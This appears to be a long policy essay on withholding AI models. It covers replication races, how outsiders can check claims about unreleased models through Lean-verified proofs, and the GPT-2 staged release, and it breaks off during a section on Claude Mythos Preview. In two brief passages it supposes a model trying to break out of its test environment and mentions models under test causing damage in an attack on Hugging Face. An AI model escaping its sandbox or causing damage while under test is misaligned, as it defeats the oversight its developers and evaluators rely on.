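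The study also estimates how much smaller disclosures helped. Publishing all of a model's training settings saved a copier about 8% of the total computing cost. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had more staff and experience, by about two weeks. Cottier ranks insights about method as potentially the most harmful to publish, followed by the models themselves and then training code. Much of this is based on interviews and rough estimates from nine models in a single field, and some figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. Still, the ranking suggests that a developer that carefully guards its weights but publishes its best ideas is releasing the more harmful of the two.

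**AlphaFold 2.** A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had long wanted to predict the shape from the chain. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than any other entry in CASP14, a round of a biennial contest. The company outlined its approach at the contest's conference but had not yet published the full method.

A team centred on the University of Washington tried to get similar results. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five features taken from DeepMind's talk, including a network that passes information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts. They tried different combinations of the five. A network with these two tracks did better than their earlier program, and adding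 a third track for the positions of the atoms in space improved it further. The resulting program, RoseTTAFold, was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2 had been in the contest.

Baek and colleagues openly attribute their work to DeepMind's results, which had "intrigued" them. But their laboratory had entered the same contest and produced the next best method, so DeepMind's success redirected a strong group already working on the problem. They also write that AlphaFold 2 raised the question of whether anyone outside a leading AI company could reach such accuracy. In the calculation above, a rival estimates its *own* chance of success, and another company's success is good evidence about that only if the rival has comparable people and machines. DeepMind revealed both that its approach worked and roughly how, so this case can't show how far the team would have got knowing only that it worked.

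In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicted how proteins fit together with other molecules. It let scientists use the model through a website but held back the code and weights. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company said this balanced research access against its commercial interests. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the work. Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* that several groups were trying to build fully accessible versions by early June. In November, Google DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and made the weights available to academics on request.

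The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 were themselves a reason to replicate it. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* attributes the "global race" to build a substitute to the limits on openness and commercial use. A drug company would have had much less reason to fund a replica if it could have downloaded the original. MIT's substitute, Boltz-1, reached a similar standard before the end of 2024 and was free for anyone to use. A year later, a consortium was still working on OpenFold3, which it intended as an exact reproduction, according to Drug Discovery Online (2025). Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* has since reported that several newer open models beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests, though Tamarind has a commercial interest in the field.

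Google withheld Imagen, a model that made pictures from written descriptions, citing the risk of misuse. A group at Stability AI followed the design in Google's paper to build DeepFloyd IF, and released its weights in April 2023, 11 months after the paper appeared. Stable Diffusion reached the public sooner, three months after Google announced Imagen, but it is weaker evidence of the announcement's influence because its researchers had published its method in December 2021, five months before the announcement. Its release therefore doesn't show that withholding is futile or that announcements spread quickly.

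Voicebox could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Meta published the method but withheld the model and code because of the potential for misuse. Other companies were already selling voice cloning, so the announcement did not reveal that it was possible, but it did add to what researchers knew about one way of doing it. F5-TTS, an open model released 16 months later, in October 2024, used the same general approach of training a network to fill in missing stretches of speech. That gap is little evidence of when criminals became able to fake a voice, since they could already do so with other products.

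**o1 and DeepSeek-R1.** In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published o1's scores, and charts showing that it improved with more *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) and more time to reason. The company did not explain the training method, and it showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November and published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining how it was trained.

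OpenAI disclosed less about how o1 worked than developers had disclosed about any of the other five systems, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, within about four months. DeepSeek was well placed to act on the news because it had described its own form of reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek credits OpenAI's models with being the first to gain from longer reasoning. DeepSeek most likely learned from o1 which of its existing lines of work deserved more effort. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is right, DeepSeek benefited from access to a product as well as from the news.

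The table probably exaggerates how readily others copy a withheld system, because famous replications are easy to find. One counterexample is Face2Face, a technique for altering live video, which nobody had made into an easy-to-use product after three years. Outsiders also can't count results that a company kept secret and nobody else found. Within these limits, the cases suggest that announcements more often bring replications forward by months than cause work that would otherwise never have happened. The effect may be larger for a result that no other group is already pursuing, but the table has no example of one.

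### Keeping the result quiet

A developer can avoid the idea hazard by announcing nothing, and several did so for a while. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly out of concern about what others would do with the results. A senior member of OpenAI described the delay of the GPT-3 paper as one of the few precautions available, but added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." The paper argues instead that both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly.

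Secrets of this kind also leak. In early 2020 a journalist described an unannounced OpenAI project that seems to have been the image generator DALL-E, 11 months before the company revealed it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that the spread of any scientific secret was "merely a matter of time". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the first years of the nuclear arms race, he wrote that a secret is always less safe when it depends on people's integrity than when it depends on the difficulty of the discovery. Never building a model therefore has an advantage over withholding it. If nobody has built it, no employee can reveal that it can be done, and a rival has to find that out for itself.

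Bostrom draws a similar lesson from military research. A country with a comfortable lead may be worse off if it invents the next weapon, because it may be unable to keep secret anything more than about one generation ahead of its enemies. Faster invention would then push both sides towards more destructive weapons without widening the lead. For an AI company in this position, the downsides of building a model would include its rivals' version of it. A company that is level with its rivals reveals less that they don't already know.

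Not building a model keeps its feasibility secret only if the developer is careful about how it explains the decision. Suppose a respected laboratory says it won't train a certain model because the model would be too dangerous. The laboratory has no result to leak, but it has told its rivals that its experts expect the model to work. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration, but it could still persuade a rival to try if that rival had put its chances of success at just under one in three.

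## What can outsiders know about a model they cannot use?

A laboratory that has built a model can offer more than its experts' opinion that such a model would work. How much outsiders should believe the laboratory depends on what they can check without using the model. The developer's unsupported claim is the weakest evidence. A system card is somewhat better, and a test by an outside body with access to the model is usually better still. The strongest evidence is work by the model that anyone can verify.

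### From a company's word to an outside test

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because it concerned a public list. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It didn't identify the problems, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

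A system card is still the developer's own account, but it commits the developer to particular tests and scores, and readers can look for weak reasoning in it, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report. But readers can't tell whether the developer left out a test that went badly.

Outside testers can choose the questions and see the answers, as several organizations did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but they see only the version they receive. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 and later found that the released model did worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent set of hard problems, and that this became public only after the company had achieved a record score on it.

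The developer also decides whether its model takes part in outside tests. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. It claimed six solutions and later withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that Anthropic helped fund a later round but did not submit a model.

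### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean removes much of the need for expert review. It is a programming language in which an author states a theorem and writes out the steps of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones and a few basic axioms. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so programmers have written other versions of the kernel in different languages, which are unlikely to share the same bug (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

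The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. An author could state something weaker under a famous name, or add the famous conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. So somebody has to check the statement and the axioms, which is far less work than reading a long proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model that it had neither released nor named. It sorted them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Human experts still need to check the others.

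The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error.

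Few specialists have reported on more than a handful of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He thought seven were notable and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describing a colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

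Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, posted his proof on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says that the points where a function called zeta equals zero, apart from a family that mathematicians already understand, all lie on the line where the real part of the number is 1/2. If so, prime numbers occur about as evenly as they could.

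Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. According to Hindustan Times, a machine had also drafted a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Referees therefore could not review the proof in the usual way, but anyone with a suitable computer could check it. The next day the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, jointly certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers. Two of these have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

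The statement was easier to trust because other people had written it before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the version in the library, so he could not have made the problem easier by rewording it.

When Sutherland checked the proof separately, all 175,187 of its files compiled and its main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he also tested whether the proof yielded other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* noted that some of his full re-runs were still in progress on 22 November.

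Alpöge said that his method also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a name for several statements of different breadth. Sutherland's checks confirm the version for functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader versions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the original problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not indicate doubt about the proof.

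### What a correct proof leaves out

Although the proof has passed all these checks, outsiders still can't be sure which model helped find it. Mills reported that it was an unreleased version of Claude. Alpöge's note did not name the version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentioned an unreleased research version in connection with mathematics, but that was in September, before work on this proof began.

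The Lean files also don't record who contributed what. Alpöge says he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in it doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. His account is plausible and unusually candid, but it is still testimony from an employee of the developer.

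A correct proof also doesn't show how often the model fails. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Dividing the 372 families or 722 manuscripts by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because one family may answer several problems, several manuscripts may answer one, and OpenAI may have left out correct answers it considered minor. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

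The cost is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI said that the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If every problem took that much, solved or not, the total was equivalent to 12,000 hours, or 17 for each published manuscript and 32 for each family. In August OpenAI had put the cost of ten earlier results at under $2,000 each, but the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

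It isn't clear who chose the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed its own problems. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the 722 manuscripts show that the model can find questions it is able to answer, which is a useful skill but different from solving problems that have defeated people for decades.

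One of OpenAI's manuscripts reportedly claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alpöge's proof implies that this claim is true, since it shows that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. But the manuscript's own argument could still be wrong, or correct but unoriginal. In August mathematicians complained that OpenAI had failed to cite earlier work, and one of them told Scientific American (2026) that the company should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

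Outsiders can learn even less from mathematical results about how a model behaves in other kinds of work. A model could write the same proof whether it followed every instruction or tried to break out of its test environment. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs to know about such an attempt, but checking the proof in Lean would not reveal it.

### Is "too dangerous to release" just publicity?

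A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release advertises the model's power without letting outsiders test it. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2 in 2019. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the full model, but objected to how the company handled the decision. OpenAI had let a few journalists, but not academics, use the model before publication, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. The company published a bulleted list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment.

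OpenAI compared its decision to "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker fixes it. EFF rejected the comparison because no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text and OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

Companies have much more money at stake in 2026. Lee suggests that the 722 manuscripts could help OpenAI by making its models look close to human-level intelligence before a planned stock-market listing, at a reported valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, had urged companies not to turn breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

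Alpöge's announcement came just after Anthropic's record-breaking share sale. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation. On 15 November, five days before the announcement, he had asked Amodei about making the result public. A company hoping to use the proof to sell shares would have preferred to announce it before the sale, though rules on what companies may say around a sale could also explain the wait.

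Other evidence makes publicity a poor general explanation for withholding. Anthropic did not call Model 2 too dangerous to sell, and OpenAI wrote its GPT-3 paper to be dull. A company that withholds a model also gives up the revenue from selling it. The abilities are real, since the Lean proofs are correct whatever the companies' motives were. The attack on Hugging Face showed that models under test can do damage.

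None of this proves that a particular model is too dangerous to release. Mathematics is an unusually good case for outsiders because the developer can publish the model's best work without hurting anyone. If a model is good at breaking into computers, the equivalent of a Lean proof is a working attack, which the developer has good reason to keep private at least until the victims have fixed the flaw. Outsiders therefore tend to get much better evidence about harmless abilities than about the ones that could justify withholding the model.

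A developer can still make its claim that a model is dangerous easier to believe by publishing an analysis of the danger, letting outsiders test the model, and saying what would have to change before release. EFF found all of this missing in 2019. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release of the model but has given no date. The accusation that companies are seeking publicity is more convincing as a criticism of how they announce such models than of their decision to withhold them.

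### Work that nobody else can repeat

Scientists usually want to repeat an experiment as well as check its result. In September OpenAI's unreleased model produced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Anyone can check the result by running the Lean proof. But only organisations able to spend on the same scale could reproduce work of this kind, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Withholding the model adds another obstacle, because even a rich university can't buy time on it.

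The advisory group warned that using private models for research could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". On 29 September it asked companies to stop testing hard problems on such models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A week later OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts from a private model. It gave an average cost and the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts.

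A mathematician who had the prompts but not the model could judge how much help the model had received, but she couldn't change a few words of a prompt to see whether the model still succeeded, or run it a hundred times and count the failures. EFF similarly complained that withholding GPT-2 stopped independent researchers from studying the risks OpenAI had named and looking for ways to reduce them. It contrasted GPT-2 with BERT, a language model that Google had released openly a few months earlier and that had already led to much new research.

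The loss is smaller in mathematics than in most sciences, because a theorem remains true even if nobody can repeat its discovery. Number theorists have proved many results that assume some version of the Riemann hypothesis. They can now drop that assumption wherever the version Alpöge proved is enough, without using Claude or asking Anthropic's permission. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that other researchers have since built on the result.

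If the companies had never built these models, mathematicians would have had to find the results some other way or do without them. Mathematicians can now build on the results, but they depend on the companies to ask the models further questions.

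## What did the staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

Researchers also complained in 2019 that they couldn't study GPT-2, but they had to wait only nine months. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February and published the smallest of its four versions the same day. It then released the others one at a time, ending with the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and a few partners studied the larger versions, and several outside groups built their own models.

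OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given the opening of a news story, it could write several more paragraphs with plausible names and quotations, though it often took a few attempts to get a good result. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the release, says the company's main fears were that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email, or fill social media with abuse.

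| Date in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | An updated report and a better detector |

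OpenAI withheld the model only partly because it feared misuse. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, includes an account from a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron. Cameron remembered people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He later had it write fake stories about Brexit and was startled by how good they were. But he also called the decision to withhold it "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to advance quickly and wanted researchers to start changing their publishing habits before the need became urgent.

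OpenAI was also worried about being overtaken. In January 2019, Google researchers had described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar design. Cameron assumed Google would release such a model in the usual way, and he wanted OpenAI to draw attention to the risks first.

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May. In February it had said it was withholding the model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. Its early critics were therefore arguing about a model that might never have become public.

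### What OpenAI and its partners learned

Four academic groups got access to the larger versions. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, they had to report their progress every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. They used each of the three larger versions to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, and nobody picked out the best stories. They recruited 200 people for each version through a website that pays for small tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was.

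On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, although the full model produced more of the top-scoring stories. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. None said they thought a machine had written the story, even though one story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

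By this measure, the August version delivered about three-quarters of the improvement from the May version to the full model, so OpenAI gained little protection against fake news by withholding the full model for another 11 weeks. But the study covered only one news topic and didn't measure how much time or money the model would save a propagandist.

Meanwhile, OpenAI worked on detecting the model's text. It tested its detectors on an equal mixture of human and machine writing, where guessing would be right half the time. The simplest detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest. A better one, which OpenAI built from the language model RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time for the largest version, but it was less reliable on passages shorter than about 70 words.

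Even 95% accuracy isn't good enough for a social network to act on. Suppose that a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and that the detector is right about 95% of the machine's posts and 95% of people's. It would flag 95 posts by the machine and 495 by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that websites also consider how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address, and similar signs.

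An attacker could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI tried this with Amazon reviews, detection accuracy fell to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. The resulting models reproduced the vocabulary and, mostly, the arguments of their sources. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of their output, though it rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated.

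OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted that interest. If so, this was a mild case of Bostrom's attention hazard.

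The search could not reveal much about the most capable attackers. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but not what they or sophisticated criminals were doing. It expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills. Some of them would have been able to use the finished weights but not to train such a model. OpenAI found little sign that these people were close to doing serious harm, and governments could afford to build their own models.

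### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In late May 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model designed to write fake news and about as large as the full GPT-2. Given details such as a headline and a web address, Grover wrote a matching article. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The group had first asked to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only limited use of a smaller version. The researchers then built Grover in about two months.

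Zellers's group argued that defenders needed the generator because a model that writes fake news is also the best tool for recognising it. A detector they adapted from their largest model identified text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Zellers told Shevlane about such generators, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." He expected adversaries to build better ones eventually, and thought researchers would be unable to counter them if they had never been able to study one.

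Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a generator also helps people misuse it, and that attackers can evade detectors. They also had evidence against the claim that the generator is the best detector. RoBERTa isn't designed to generate text, but detectors based on it consistently outperformed those based on GPT-2 models of similar size. OpenAI needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train the RoBERTa detectors, and it had published such samples in May. A developer can therefore help defenders considerably without giving them the model.

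But published samples don't cover every version an attacker could make by fine-tuning. To prepare for the others, defenders need the weights or the kind of access Middlebury had. A good detector is also useful only if websites adopt it and readers care about the result, as Zellers accepted when Shevlane questioned him.

At first, Zellers published the training code, the smaller generators and all the detectors, but not his largest generator. He sent that one to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. In September his group released it to everyone, on the grounds that other large models were already available.

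### Connor Leahy's decision

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He suspected that OpenAI was withholding its model out of corporate greed, and the secrecy made copying it more attractive. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he told Shevlane. The project took him about 200 hours and used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him for free.

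Leahy now faced the same choice as OpenAI, and within days he had heard two different arguments for withholding the model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained how propagandists might use it. Leahy took the danger more seriously after that conversation but was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he worried that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and feel pressure to release them in a hurry. He thought that respecting OpenAI's caution now would help to establish the right habits.

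This argument persuaded Leahy immediately, and he kept his model private. He wanted researchers to be able to take their time over a worrying model without being mocked, and he didn't want to become the famous example of someone who refused to cooperate.

The student's model turned out to be much weaker than he had believed, so publishing it would have mattered less than either side expected. His announcement had already somewhat weakened the case for staged release, because it suggested that a student with free computing time could copy GPT-2. Zellers shared the announcement and argued that it reflected badly on OpenAI's approach.

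On the other hand, Leahy could set an example only because people knew about his model. If he had quietly decided not to build it, or had built it and told nobody, other researchers would have had no example to follow. A developer who withholds a model to change how other people behave has to accept some of the risks of announcing it.

### How long did the delay last?

Critics had expected somebody to copy GPT-2 quickly. An assistant professor at New York University thought one person with enough computing power could do it within a month or two. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, expected it to take at least a couple of months. He calculated that renting 80 graphics chips for a month would cost about $50,000, and allowed the same amount again for trial and error.

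Howard welcomed the chance for people to prepare, but he worried that a price of $100,000 would exclude small organisations that might help with defence, while a foreign government trying to influence an election could easily afford it. He thought releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave people with fewer defences, and he did not decide which to favour.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued for withholding the full model in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He worried mainly about fake public support for a cause, because GPT-2 could cheaply write any number of short, varied comments. Websites could respond by ending anonymity, and people could stop listening to strangers, but he thought either would spoil much of what was good about the internet. He agreed that a copy would probably appear within a few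 months and that governments and large companies could build their own, but he thought withholding the model would still give lawmakers some time. He would have accepted a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem before it ended.

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a model comparable to GPT-2 that anyone could download. This was six months after GPT-2 was announced and two days after OpenAI's third release. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access from OpenAI. On most tests their model did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They used $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, but most of it went on unnecessary experiments, and the first of their ten models was the best. A single training run cost roughly $25,000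 to $50,000 at the time. Gokaslan thought somebody willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

In September Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model whose users could more easily control the style and subject of the text. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success, estimating that it kept a model like the full GPT-2 from malicious users for about four to seven months. Withholding the full model for the final 11 weeks achieved very little, because the Brown students' copy was already online. Cameron admitted that OpenAI released the full version partly because similar models had spread.

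Technical difficulty explains only about half of the six months. Grover showed in May that a university group could build a model of this size, and researchers at Facebook and Harvard had one nearly as large in June. Neither group put its generator online that summer. So for almost three months, the public lacked such a model because the people who had one did not publish it.

Google's commercial interests favored release. Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team all used Google's chips. Gokaslan believed that Google wanted researchers to publish work on large models that ran most easily on its hardware, so that others would pay to use that hardware. The Google team that supplied the Brown students asked them to release their copy quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

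The delay probably prevented little harm from GPT-2 itself. OpenAI saw no significant misuse of the versions it had already released, including one that readers found almost as credible as the full model. So the full model probably would not have caused a wave of fake news in February, although OpenAI could have missed misuse by the best-equipped attackers. The delay did give OpenAI time to build its better detector before it released the full model. But anyone could already download the Brown copy by then, and the detector was not reliable enough for websites to use without other checks.

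### GPT-2 as a precedent

Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face announced in May 2019 that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same with its own model, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Nvidia published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, but did not release the weights. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion parameters.

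These companies didn't necessarily share OpenAI's fears. Cameron told Shevlane that Nvidia had wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane couldn't interview the people behind several of the less publicized decisions. If Cameron was right, OpenAI had changed what a company could publish without controversy. That change might influence even developers who thought the danger was imaginary, but only while journalists and the public remained interested.

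The precedent was weaker in universities. A company can stop its researchers from publishing, and usually has policy, legal and public relations staff who worry about the consequences. A university department has little power to do this, and academics advance their careers by publishing. At one of the main AI conferences in 2020, 54% of the papers came from authors with only academic affiliations.

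OpenAI could have done more to win these researchers over. Gokaslan and Cohen had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no reply. They, Zellers's group and Salesforce all released their models without first consulting OpenAI's policy team. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they mostly couldn't find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, and recommended better communication between laboratories. Shevlane thinks that giving more researchers access would have strengthened staged release, since some people copied GPT-2 because they couldn't use the original.

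Leahy and Zelikman both valued GPT-2 as a chance to practise on a model that could not cause a catastrophe. But if a developer practises by issuing a public warning and little harm follows, people may take its next warning less seriously, even when the next model is much more dangerous.

OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, through an API instead of publishing it in stages. Shevlane found that this brought in outside researchers more easily than the GPT-2 partnerships had. GPT-3 also needed far more computing power to train, so students were much less able to copy it. OpenAI returned to staged release in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The company had worried about surveillance, but users of the early versions found that CLIP could also guide other programs in making pictures, a use OpenAI had not considered a priority. A member of its policy team told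 Shevlane that this discovery was informing the company's thinking.

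## What did restricting the most capable models of 2026 achieve?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, its research director, Dario Amodei, argued that the world needed time to prepare. In April 2026, as chief executive of Anthropic, he gave much the same reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Mint commented that "this time, he might be right". OpenAI had found little misuse of GPT-2, but Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

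An attacker exploits such a flaw by writing code called an *exploit*, and the program's maker removes the flaw with a *patch*. Anthropic tried to get the model to software makers first so that they could patch flaws during the delay.

### The leak in March

On 26 March, before Anthropic had announced the model, Nolan (2026) revealed in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and Anthropic blamed human error. In the draft, the company described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that a wave of similar models would outpace defenders.

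The leak exposed a description of the model but not its weights. Rivals learned of Anthropic's claims 12 days before the official announcement. This probably made little difference, since OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

The draft also suggests that danger wasn't the only reason for limiting the model's release. In it, Anthropic said the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and it already planned to start with organisations that defend software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic was worried about misuse, but that worry didn't lead it to cancel a planned public launch.

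### Project Glasswing

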